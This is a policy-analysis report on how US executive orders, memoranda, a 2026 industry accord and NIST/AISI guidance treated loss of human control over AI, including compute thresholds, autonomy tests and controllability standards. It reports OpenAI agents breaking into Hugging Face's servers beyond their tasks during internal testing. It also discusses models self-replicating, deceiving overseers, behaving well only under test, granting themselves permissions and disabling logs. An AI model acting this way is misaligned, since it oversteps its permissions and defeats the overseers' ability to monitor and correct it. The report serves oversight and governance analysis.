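A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations needed in training for each parameter and each token. Producing a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

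| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

All three models have the "tens of billions" of parameters that section 3(k) requires, but only the largest would have triggered a report. The model with 400 billion parameters would have needed about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the reporting threshold.

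The formula also assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of them for each token, and only that fraction counts toward the total number of operations. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion for each token would need about 6 × 10^24 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, well below the threshold.

Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, had a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of such data would have exceeded it. The drafters evidently thought that a fairly small model could be dangerous if it specialised in biology.

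The order made no such exception for autonomy. If a developer had trained a mid-sized model specifically to run unsupervised, operate servers and manage copies of software, the order would have treated it like any other mid-sized model.

This was arguably reasonable, because a model needs to combine many skills to replicate in the wild, including programming, planning and dealing with people, and in 2023 the models with the widest skills were generally the ones trained with the most computing power. To set a lower threshold for autonomous models, officials would also have had to define autonomy. They could identify biology models by their training data, but no type of data distinguishes a model that can act by itself.

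A compute threshold is weak because it leaves out much of what happens after the main training run. Extra tools or a longer running time can make a model far better at acting alone while adding little or nothing to its training compute.

### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Their responses were the first reports under section 4.2.

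The Defense Production Act generally keeps such answers confidential, so the public does not know whether any company reported a replication test or what it found. A company could have answered the Commerce Department in full and still received no credit from Wang and colleagues.

In September 2024 the bureau proposed making the one-off survey a regular requirement. Under the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), a company would notify the bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A separate survey would cover models trained on biological data.

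The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds for models and computing clusters. It said the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule was aimed mainly at models that companies had yet to build. The bureau estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents.

The proposed rule mentions the dangers of uncontrolled AI in two places. One is its definition of a dual-use foundation model, which repeats the order's clause on evasion of human control word for word. But the duty to notify the bureau depended on computing power, so the clause would have had little practical effect. A developer that used half the computing power needed to trigger the duty would not have had to report its model, even if the model was very good at deceiving its overseers.

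The other mention is in the preamble, where the bureau gave four reasons for wanting the information:

- The defence industry needed access to advanced models.
- Unpredictable or unreliable models could cause "dangerous accidents" in military equipment and other products.
- Hostile actors could disable or manipulate a model that lacked protection against cyberattack.
- Foreign adversaries or non-state actors might use models to threaten the national defence.

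The bureau placed self-replication under the last of these reasons, beside biological weapons and software exploits. It wanted the test results partly to counteract dangerous capabilities and partly to prevent "theft or misuse" of the models by adversaries and non-state actors. The July commitments had described models copying themselves without mentioning a user, but fourteen months later the bureau discussed the same ability mainly as something an enemy might exploit.

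The legal basis partly explains this. The Defense Production Act concerns the supply of goods and services for the national defence, and an agency writing a rule under it had to show how the information served that purpose. An enemy's use of a self-replicating model fits that purpose more easily than a model's escape from a company's servers that benefits no one. The passage on accidents comes closer to unintended behaviour, but it concerns products that fail in use.

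Self-replication is also absent from the part of the proposed rule that would have had legal force. That part lists the topics the bureau's questions must address, and refers only to "relevant AI red-team testing" and other information about safety, reliability or national security risks. The bureau could have asked about self-replication under either heading, but a later official could have dropped the subject without amending the rule.

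### The end of the reporting requirement

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, and the bureau appears never to have issued a final rule. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The revocation ended the instruction to require reports from AI developers, a year after the survey went out. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could use it for the same purpose.

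The July 2023 commitments outlasted the order. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the section 4.2 rule was the closest the Biden administration came to such a regulation on replication tests. Since that rule never took effect, the promise to examine self-replication arguably still applies, although nobody is responsible for checking whether the companies keep it.

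### The White House accord of September 2026

Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI made new promises on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. All except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. The accord is one page long, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

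Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model during training and deployment
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* do not mention self-replication. They name cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor. But they also commit companies to monitoring the "alignment" of their models (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and to ensuring that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

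The accord is in one respect a stronger promise about loss of control than anything the companies signed in 2023, because it promises to prevent a kind of behaviour, whereas the earlier commitment was to give attention to an ability. That behaviour closely matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face two months before the accord. The accord also covers training, so it applies before a company releases a model. A model would violate it by breaking into another company's servers to copy itself there, but might not violate it by quietly making extra copies on servers it was already allowed to use.

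The external auditor is another improvement on 2023, when companies promised outside red-teaming but nobody independent had to check their safeguards. The improvement may be modest because, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards among themselves.

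Section 4.2 required a company to send its test results to the Commerce Department, whereas under the accord the internal teams and the auditor report to a committee of the company's own board. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, but it sets no date.

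## How did the October 2024 National Security Memorandum treat autonomous AI?

President Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, known as NSM-25, treated autonomous AI as something for the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test. One clause in section 3.3 lists "system autonomy" among the risks. Another instructs AISI to seek tests of whether models can "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". The memorandum's objectives do not mention autonomous AI. President Trump replaced NSM-25 in June 2026 with a memorandum that has no such tests but requires AI used for national security to be "steerable, and controllable".

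### The objectives and the definition of AI safety

The Biden administration set out three objectives in section 2:

- to lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- to harness powerful AI, with appropriate safeguards, for national security
- to cultivate a stable and responsible framework for international AI governance

None of the memorandum's objectives mentions loss of control, and the word "control" does not appear in the section. Each objective refers to risk in general terms. Under the objective on leadership, for instance, the government must "rigorously assess and help mitigate the risks that AI systems could pose".

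The memorandum gives far more space to the danger of falling behind other countries than to autonomous AI. Section 1 warns that if the government is slow to use AI, it "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". Officials emphasized the same danger when they briefed reporters the day before the release. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), one of them worried about "strategic surprise" by rivals such as China. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) mentions autonomy only in the title of an international declaration on military AI.

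After a sentence about misuse, Section 1 adds that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems and processes lack sufficient protections. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a set of comments on the memorandum by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre called this line significant because so much of the rest of the memorandum is about speeding up adoption. But the line is broad enough to cover both a targeting program that mistakes a bus for a tank and a system that escapes its operators.

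Section 3.3(a) is just as broad, referring to risks "including those stemming from deliberate misuse and accidents". Loss of control would be an accident to the developer, but the word usually suggests a malfunction, and a system that evades its overseers may be performing very well.

The strongest argument that the memorandum's objectives include preventing loss of control depends on a definition in section 7. The leadership objective is about "safe" AI, and section 7 defines "AI safety" to include reducing harm from the "unintended behavior" of models. An AI system that evades its operators is plainly doing something unintended, so the two passages, read together, make it US policy to lead the world in developing AI that does not evade its operators. No equally good argument can be made from Executive Order 14110, because it has no such definition of safety.

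The administration declared safety an aim and defined it broadly enough to include loss of control, but it did not say that it aimed to keep AI systems under human control. The definition also covers misuse, accidents and other unintended behavior, such as a chatbot inventing a train time.

Section 7 also adopts the definitions in Executive Order 14110, so the memorandum's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" includes the order's example of a model that permits the evasion of human control. The memorandum uses this term for the models that AISI must write guidance on and warn developers about.

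The memorandum's testing provisions covered "frontier AI models", meaning general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance, whether or not anyone suspected a problem with them. This is a sensible way to choose models for autonomy tests, since the developer may not know about a problem beforehand.

### What "system autonomy" meant

Section 3.3(c) required the Commerce Department, acting through AISI, to establish "an enduring capability" to lead voluntary, unclassified safety tests of frontier models before deployment. The tests were to cover risks relating to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy. Caleb Withers of CNAS contrasted this lasting role with the many one-time reports required by the 2023 order.

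The memorandum's instruction on autonomy was firmer than the one on civil rights. The tests had to address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression only "as appropriate", a qualifier the memorandum did not apply to autonomy in the same way. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's summary, omits this difference and lists all these subjects together as risks that the tests "must assess".

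The memorandum does not define "system autonomy", but in section 3.3(c) the term presumably refers to what private developers' models could do by themselves. AISI was to test those models. Section 3.3(d) excludes AI that the government might use for national security from AISI's responsibilities and leaves its evaluation to the agencies considering it, so section 3.3(c) is unlikely to be about weapons. In national security circles, though, "autonomy" often refers to weapons, and the first question on the press call was about a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The officials replied by pointing to the Pentagon's existing directive on such weapons and to the international declaration.

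The best clue is section 3.3(e)(i), which lists the capabilities that AISI's first tests had to assess:

- aiding offensive cyber operations
- accelerating the development of biological or chemical weapons
- autonomously carrying out malicious behaviour
- automating the development and deployment of other models "with such capabilities"
- giving rise to other risks that AISI identified

The items on cyber operations and weapons match the risks of the same name in section 3.3(c), leaving malicious behaviour and the automated development of models to match "system autonomy". The two lists may not have been meant to correspond, but if they were, autonomy meant a model's ability to do harm without help and to produce other models that could do harm.

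Neither list mentions self-replication, although a year earlier it had been one of only four subjects on which developers had to report test results immediately. AISI could still have tested for it as a form of autonomy or as another risk.

Commentators at the time paid little attention to the memorandum's treatment of autonomous AI. The American Institute of Physics's science policy news service mentioned the cyber, biological and chemical tests but not autonomy. CNAS researchers commented on section 3.3(c), but their comment was about privacy. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the instruction to test two models but ends the quotation just before the list of capabilities.

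### Does "malicious" imply a human culprit?

Section 3.3(e)(i) describes models that could "aid" or "accelerate" a person's work on cyberattacks or weapons, and models that could "autonomously carry out" malicious behaviour. The second description is the closest the memorandum comes to describing an AI system that acts outside human control, but the word "malicious" makes it ambiguous.

Malice normally requires a bad intention, and elsewhere the memorandum uses the word about people. It refers to "malicious actors", and its definition of AI safety lists "malicious use" separately from "unintended behavior". If the word has the same sense here, the typical case is a criminal who tells a model to empty strangers' bank accounts and leaves it to work unsupervised. Nobody has lost control of the model in that case.

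However, the clause refers to malicious *behaviour* by the model. Security specialists call a program malicious because of what it does to a computer, without supposing it has motives. If the drafters had wanted to cover only people's misuse of models, they could have written "malicious use", as they did in section 7. The clause most naturally covers any seriously harmful conduct that a model can carry out by itself, whether or not a person started it.

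The ambiguity matters less than it might because the clause is about "capabilities". A tester can find out whether a model can run a long cyberattack alone by telling it to try. The result is equally informative whether the concern is a criminal using the model or the model escaping its developer's control.

This kind of capability test does not show whether a model would attack anyone unasked, and the clause does not require an experiment to find out. A capability test of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could have shown beforehand that they were able to break in, but not that they would do so when their tasks did not call for it.

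The word "malicious" also leaves out milder conduct that could weaken human control. A model might give itself extra permissions to finish a job sooner, or switch off a log that was slowing it down. Few people would call either malicious. AISI could have looked for such conduct under "other risks", but it did not have to.

The item on automating the development of other models was new. It does not appear in the July 2023 commitments on testing, in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model or in its interim list of test results to report. It also differs from self-replication, because a newly developed model may have abilities that nobody has tested. A copy has the same weights as the original, so testing the original reveals a good deal about the copy.

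"Such capabilities" refers to the dangers earlier in the list. A model that was mediocre at hacking would therefore qualify if it could build and deploy another model that was good at it. Again, this need not involve loss of control, since a hostile government might want a model to do this.

The memorandum only required AISI to "pursue" tests that developers could decline, so AISI would have complied by asking even if every developer had refused. The tests also had to take place before public release, so they might not cover a model that a company kept for its own use.

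### What the other risks received

AISI also had to write guidance for developers on managing the risks of dual-use foundation models. Section 3.3(e)(ii) lists five topics for it:

1. how to measure capabilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons and to automated cyberattacks
2. how to address societal risks, such as harassment and impersonation
3. how to prevent malicious or improper use
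4. how to test whether safeguards work
5. how to manage risks throughout development and deployment

This list omits autonomy, which is odd because the definition of a dual-use foundation model names evasion of human control as an example. The list is open, so AISI could have added autonomy, and its advice on safeguards might have helped anyway. But developers could not count on the guidance to explain how to measure a model's ability to act alone.

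Section 3.3(e)(iii) might have filled part of the gap. It required AISI to develop or recommend ways of assessing general abilities, including code generation and reasoning. Withers welcomed this because, in 2024, frontier models struggled to stay "on track" during long tasks. He thought overcoming this weakness could transform fields from autonomous hacking to weapons research. The ability to stay on track also matters to loss of control, so a good measure of it would have been useful evidence about that risk, though the memorandum does not mention this ability.

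Sections 3.3(f) and (g) ordered classified testing, again without autonomy:

| Risk | AISI's unclassified tests | Measurement guidance | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, starting with a roadmap and a pilot project |
| Nuclear weapons | No, left to the Energy Department | No | Yes, by the Energy Department |
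| Autonomy | Yes | No | No |

The memorandum describes the classified tests mostly in terms of misuse. The NSA was to assess how far AI systems, "if misused", could speed up cyberattacks, and the biological and chemical evaluations were about "deliberate" threats. Some results would still have been informative about autonomous systems, because a model needs many of the same hacking skills whether or not a person directs it.

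There may be a good reason for leaving autonomy out of the classified programme. Withers considered classified tests necessary because the government holds much of the best data on weapons, and testers cannot see the full extent of the risk without it. This is clearest for nuclear weapons. As far as outsiders can tell, the government had no comparable secrets about how a language model might evade its operators, so AISI could probably do most of that testing in the open. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that officials thought autonomy unimportant.

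The lack of detail is stronger evidence. The Energy Department had to complete its initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, testing the model as supplied and, as appropriate, after fine-tuning that could improve its performance. It also had to build automated tests, update them regularly and provide an interface for human red-teaming.

Nothing like this exists for autonomy, though it would have been just as useful there. For example, the 2023 test of whether GPT-4 could replicate itself did not include the fine-tuning step.

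### What happened after a dangerous finding

Under section 3.3(e)(i), AISI had to share the risks it found with the developer, the president's national security adviser and other agencies, along with any measures that seemed appropriate before deployment. Section 3.3(e)(iv) made AISI the channel for warning a developer about a model whose capabilities "could be used to harm public safety significantly". This wording suits misuse better than loss of control because it presupposes a user, and the drafters seem to have had misuse in mind. Officials would very likely still warn a developer about an escaping model.

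AISI also had to report to the president at least once a year, summarising the results of its safety assessments, stating whether it had considered any mitigation necessary and how well that mitigation had worked, and judging the quality of the testing methods. The Energy Department's equivalent report on nuclear and radiological risks had to recommend whether "corrective action" was necessary. The memorandum did not provide for any action after the president received either report.

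The memorandum gave agencies more than 80 compulsory assignments but placed no mandatory obligations on private firms, according to Shaw (2025) in *The National Security Memo on AI*. A reporter on the press call asked whether the administration wanted to make companies' voluntary commitments more "ironclad". An official answered that discussions with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum was mainly about the government's own commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) welcomed the stronger role for AISI but called for "compulsory requirements for safe AI".

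It is partly unfair to criticize the memorandum for not imposing duties on companies, because a president cannot create such duties without authority from Congress. But Biden could have used the government's position as a customer, for example by telling agencies not to buy a model that had failed an autonomy test until the developer fixed it. Section 3.3 contains no such instruction. A separate framework, published the same day, governed national security agencies' own use of AI.

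### The classified annex

An official on the press call said the memorandum's classified annex "primarily addresses adversary threats", so it may also have covered other subjects. The annex gave agencies instructions, since Section 6 required departments to report on their taskings in all sections of the memorandum, "including this memorandum's classified annex". One of those instructions might have concerned autonomous AI.

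The annex matters less to the question of objectives, because Section 2 publicly states the three that will guide the government's activities on AI and national security. If the annex contained a fourth, the administration had chosen not to declare it.

### Deadlines under a new president

Every fixed deadline in section 3.3 fell after Biden left office on 20 January 2025. The main ones were:

| Days after signing | Date | What was due |
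|---|---|---|
| 120 | 21 February 2025 | The NSA's capability for cyber testing and the Energy Department's for nuclear and radiological testing |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | AISI's voluntary tests, guidance and benchmarks |
| 210 | 22 May 2025 | The roadmap for classified biological and chemical evaluations |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | The first reports to the president from AISI and the Energy Department |

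Only two deadlines in the public memorandum fell before the change of administration, one for a working group on procurement and the other for a coordinating group of agencies' chief AI officers. Even the 90-day deadlines fell two days after it. Biden signed the memorandum 12 days before the presidential election, so its drafters knew that somebody else would oversee most of the work. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS said that meeting any of the later deadlines would depend on the next administration's "choosing to take up the baton".

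AISI could start before its deadline because by October 2024 it already had voluntary agreements with companies to test new systems before release. It had to start early to finish while Biden was still president.

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office but left the memorandum in place. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration's AI Regulatory Approach* (2025) that the memorandum was still in effect on 2 April 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the new administration to re-evaluate it, because Trump's January 2025 AI order required a review of policies that came from Biden's order.

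The memorandum was therefore formally in force when the April and July 2025 deadlines arrived, but agencies may have stopped following it. As Shaw points out, a president can, without issuing any document, direct agency heads to stop carrying out parts of a memorandum. AISI also did not have to publish its report to the president, so the lack of a public report would not show that AISI never wrote one.

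Shaw had thought the testing provisions might survive because they put no obligations on companies. They formally remained in place for more than 16 months of Trump's second term.

### NSPM-11 and "controllable" AI

Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said that Biden's memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and had made the military dependent on single vendors. It did not mention the tests of autonomous behaviour, so the repeal is poor evidence that the new administration had considered and rejected them.

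Still, NSPM-11 has no equivalent of the tests. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written by former officials Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, assesses the change. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that Biden's framework had sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing. The new approach brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of their contracts.

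Under the policy section of NSPM-11, the AI that these agencies adopt must be steerable and controllable. Section 6 defines both words:

- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor how a system runs and what it produces, and to "take corrective action" when necessary.
- **Steerability** is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.

People cannot monitor a system that hides what it is doing, and they cannot take corrective action against one that blocks its own shutdown or runs copies elsewhere. The definition of controllability is therefore close to the opposite of loss of control. The definition also supports a requirement that the president declared to be policy, so NSPM-11 makes human control over AI systems a stated objective, which NSM-25 never did.

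However, the objective applies only to AI that national security agencies adopt, not to what a company builds or runs for itself. The attack on Hugging Face, about five weeks after Trump signed NSPM-11, fell outside the objective because it occurred during OpenAI's internal testing. Section 3.3 of NSM-25 focused instead on what private companies' models might do to the public.

The definition of controllability also does not specify how quickly people must be able to act or whether they must be able to shut the system down. An agency could therefore argue that a system is controllable if its staff can retrain it next month. Nguyen takes the definition to mean that a system is "severable the moment it goes wrong", which would be a strong safeguard but goes beyond the text. The definition also covers ordinary faults, such as a logistics program that keeps ordering the wrong parts.

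Steerability concerns the goals a system pursues, and Nguyen describes the standard as being steerable "to the commander's intent". The memorandum does not explain "internal behavior". If the phrase covers what happens inside a model as well as its answers, an agency would need a way to inspect the model's workings. If it means only that the system does as instructed, a model could pass by behaving well only during testing. Monitoring the model in operation might later reveal that it behaves differently outside tests.

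The same paragraph also addresses who controls military AI, requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military relies on. Nguyen connects this requirement to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

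The definitions of controllability and steerability are about the relationship between people and the system. They do not mention vendors, which a separate sentence covers, so "controllable" seems to mean more than "not under a vendor's control".

The ban on vendors' "kill switches" may make loss of control harder to deal with. If a developer discovered that its model was deceiving military users, it could not switch the model off without approval, even though it might understand the fault best. Government staff would have to act instead, and how well the arrangement works depends on whether they could do so in time.

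NSPM-11 has a sanction that section 3.3 of NSM-25 lacked. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against NSPM-11's policies, which include controllability, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. A supplier whose systems repeatedly proved uncontrollable could lose its contracts, but the sanction was probably aimed at companies like Anthropic.

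Parts of NSPM-11 seem unfinished. Section 6 defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from degraded performance or lost data, but the public text never uses the term again. The definition would also fit an escaped system poorly, because the system's performance might not have degraded. A classified annex and an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons were due on 3 September 2026, so NSPM-11's public text may be as incomplete a guide as NSM-25's.

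Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change" between the two memoranda. He is thinking mainly of human responsibility and the chain of command, and he has a good case there. There is less continuity on autonomous AI, because the Trump memorandum drops the tests of what frontier models can do alone and adds a standard for the government's own systems. Horowitz also doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

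Nguyen raises the more technical concern that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it". The director of national intelligence and the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the NSA, had until 3 October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing AI systems. They are to publish these methods only "where appropriate", so the public may never learn what a system has to do to count as controllable.

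## What did NIST and the US AI Safety Institute advise and test?

Executive Order 14110 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write technical guidance on dangerous AI. The guidance covered known faults of generative AI and deliberate misuse of large models, but its scope statements left out loss of control. The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small body within NIST, came closer to addressing loss of control in late 2024, when it tested how well two new models could write software and improve other models on their own. Those tests measured skill, so they could not show whether either model would try to evade its overseers.

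### The instructions in section 4.1

Section 4.1(a) gave NIST 270 days to produce two sets of guidelines. The first set was for developing and deploying safe AI in general and had three parts:

- a companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content
- a companion to its Secure Software Development Framework, covering generative AI and dual-use foundation models
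- an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI, with a focus on "capabilities through which AI could cause harm"

The order lists two examples of such capabilities, cybersecurity and biosecurity. These correspond to the cyber and weapons examples in section 3(k), but that section's other example, evading human control, has no counterpart here. Because the list was open-ended, NIST could still have built a benchmark for evasion on its own initiative.

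The second set of guidelines was meant to help developers red-team their models, "especially" dual-use foundation models. The case for covering evasion of human control was stronger here, because the order mentions it in defining those models and defines red-teaming to include looking for undesirable system behaviour. But the order only required NIST to write "appropriate" guidelines, so its staff could choose which subjects to cover.

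That choice affected what companies would have to report, because section 4.2 required them to report any self-replication tests only until NIST produced its red-teaming guidance.

Section 4.1(b) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, also required the Department of Energy to build tools to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI systems' capabilities, which shows that the drafters were willing to have an agency prepare for abilities AI did not yet have. At a minimum, the tools had to cover nuclear, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy-security threats. Autonomy was not on this list either, and the department could do this work only to guard against the listed threats.

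NIST's record of its work under section 4.1 lists several products under the instructions on benchmarks, test environments and red-teaming, including a draft guide to managing misuse and Dioptra, free software for measuring how certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. Both concern people who attack or abuse AI. The record also lists ARIA, a programme for testing AI's effects on people and society as well as its technical performance.

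### The Generative AI Profile

In July 2024, NIST published its companion for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile or NIST AI 600-1. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and loss of control is not one of them. The 12 include access to weapons information, easier hacking, invented facts, bias, breaches of privacy, abusive images and the environmental impact of training.

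The profile covers only risks that had "an existing empirical evidence base" when it was written. It sets aside "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI [generative AI] systems". It gives no examples of these risks, but they almost certainly included loss of control, which NTIA called speculative in the same month.

This rule was defensible for a guide that any business might use. A hospital choosing a chatbot in 2024 faced much more risk from a wrong dosage than from a model copying itself to another server. Untested advice on remote dangers could also have made the useful advice harder to find.

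But NIST did not apply the rule evenly. The first risk on its list is that AI will help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and its discussion of that risk begins "In the future". NIST reported that, in recent research on planning biological attacks, language models had given people minimal help beyond what a search engine provides. It also acknowledged that some of the abilities it described were beyond existing tools.

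The evidence on self-replication in July 2024 was rather similar, since researchers had looked for the ability and found little of it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had found GPT-4 unable to replicate by itself. The profile cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which describes ARC's test, but cites it on dangerous and violent content rather than on self-replication.

NIST may have had good reasons for treating biological weapons and replication differently. The order named biosecurity in its instructions, the government had decades of experience with weapons, and a little extra help to a weapon-maker could be catastrophic. These are reasons to prioritize biological weapons, but they do not make the evidence on them less speculative than the evidence on replication.

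A footnote groups the 12 risks into malfunctions, misuse and harms to society, a scheme that NIST derived in part from the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. That report discussed loss of control as a malfunction, though only as a future risk. NIST's malfunction category covers invented facts, dangerous recommendations, privacy, bias and faulty components, but not loss of control.

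Some of what remains in the profile is relevant to human control. Under "Human-AI Configuration", it warns that people may rely too much on AI as it becomes more reliable, which could be the start of a passive loss of control. The section on invented facts mentions that a language model could deceive someone by falsely claiming to be human. NIST attributes invented facts in general to the way models predict likely text, and says that how far models can deceive people is an emerging area of study.

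NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which the profile supplements, is more direct. It lists the ability to shut down, modify or intervene in a misbehaving system among practical approaches to safety. It also advises organisations to have ways to disengage or deactivate systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. This advice would be useful whatever caused the problem, but it depends on being able to shut the system down, and loss of control is largely about cases where that fails.

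NIST said that future updates to the profile might add risks as evidence emerged, so the exclusion was provisional. The working group that informed the profile had concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, and most of the suggested actions concern those four subjects.

### The two drafts on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) released *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) as a public draft on 26 July 2024. The guidance quotes the order's whole definition of dual-use foundation models, including the clause on evading human control, but covers only the risk that the models "will be deliberately misused to cause harm".

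According to an endnote, the draft guidance "does not cover risks from accidental AI harms to public safety". The draft would therefore not apply to a model that deceived its developer without being asked to, whether or not that counted as an accident. It would apply if a person deliberately instructed a model to escape and cause damage, because that would be misuse.

The introduction also gives examples of misuse, including the risk that models will "aid deception and obfuscation", listed between cyberattacks and sexual abuse material. The words "deception" and "obfuscation" come from the order's clause on evading human control, but the introduction omits human control and refers to a model helping a person to deceive. In the same month, NTIA took the clause to mean that AI systems would themselves evade human control.

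The two agencies did not quite contradict each other. AISI was writing only about misuse, so it picked out the part of the clause that fitted, and its glossary reproduces the clause in full. Still, two bodies within one department read the same words in opposite ways within days, which is good evidence that the order had not settled what those words meant.

The limit to misuse also shaped the method. AISI proposed that, before building a model, a developer should write "threat profiles". Each profile specifies three things:

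1. the capability that causes concern
2. the person or group who might use it to do harm
3. the harmful task they might accomplish with it

A developer would then estimate the damage, decide how much risk was acceptable, measure the model's abilities and check whether its safeguards worked. This form easily fits a criminal gang using a model to attack a power company, but if a model hides its actions from its developer, there is no outside actor to put in the second line. A developer could list the model itself as the actor, but the rest of the guidance would then fit badly. For example, it advises studying the actor's motives and resources and comparing the model with other tools the actor could already use.

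Red-teaming in the draft also focuses on misuse. A team tries to get past the safeguards and misuse the model, and the developer compares the team's time and skill with a real attacker's. The developer learns whether the model will resist bad instructions, but little about what it does when its instructions are harmless and nobody seems to be watching.

Several of the recommendations would have helped with loss of control anyway. AISI advised developers to protect model weights by guarding against large amounts of data being copied out of a network, which would also hinder a model that tried to copy itself. It advised testing models with tools attached and making a serious effort to get good results from them. It also suggested that a developer might substantially change its plans, or not build a model, if other safeguards could not contain the risk of misuse. None of this was binding, and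 a developer following it would have been looking for human intruders, including dishonest employees.

AISI published a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration. The draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025), cites President Biden's earlier national security memorandum, which directed AISI to write such guidance but did not list autonomy among the topics. The draft again covered only misuse and repeated the sentence excluding accidental harms.

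The introduction no longer included the phrase about deception and obfuscation. The evasion clause remained only in the quoted definition, and the guidance did not address it. AISI added two long appendices on misuse, one covering chemical and biological weapons and the other covering cyberattacks. Evasion, the third example of serious danger in the definition, did not get an appendix.

Other changes made the guidance more modest. AISI now focused on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. This is a sensible way to judge whether a chatbot helps a poisoner, who could also find information in a library. It is harder to apply to loss of control, because the danger comes from the system itself and there may be no existing tool to compare it with.

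NIST (2025) invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, by which time the order behind it had been revoked. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, records the opening and closing of the consultation, and NIST appears never to have issued a final version. That makes it unclear whether the interim duty in section 4.2 to report self-replication tests had ended. NIST counted the July 2024 draft towards its red-teaming task, so a company could have argued that guidance now existed and the duty no longer applied. The government could have answered that a draft was not yet guidance, but the question stopped mattering once the order was revoked.

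Neither draft promises a separate AISI guide on unintended behaviour, though neither rules one out. Misuse was a reasonable place to begin, since testers could at least describe what a malicious user would want. For other risks, the first draft refers readers to the AI Risk Management Framework and the Generative AI Profile, but the profile had excluded speculative risks. A developer worried about loss of control could follow these references and find no advice about it.

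### A small institute without regulatory power

The Commerce Department announced AISI on 1 November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom. Its press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), said AISI would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". AISI would help develop standards for safety, security and testing, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could test "emerging AI risks".

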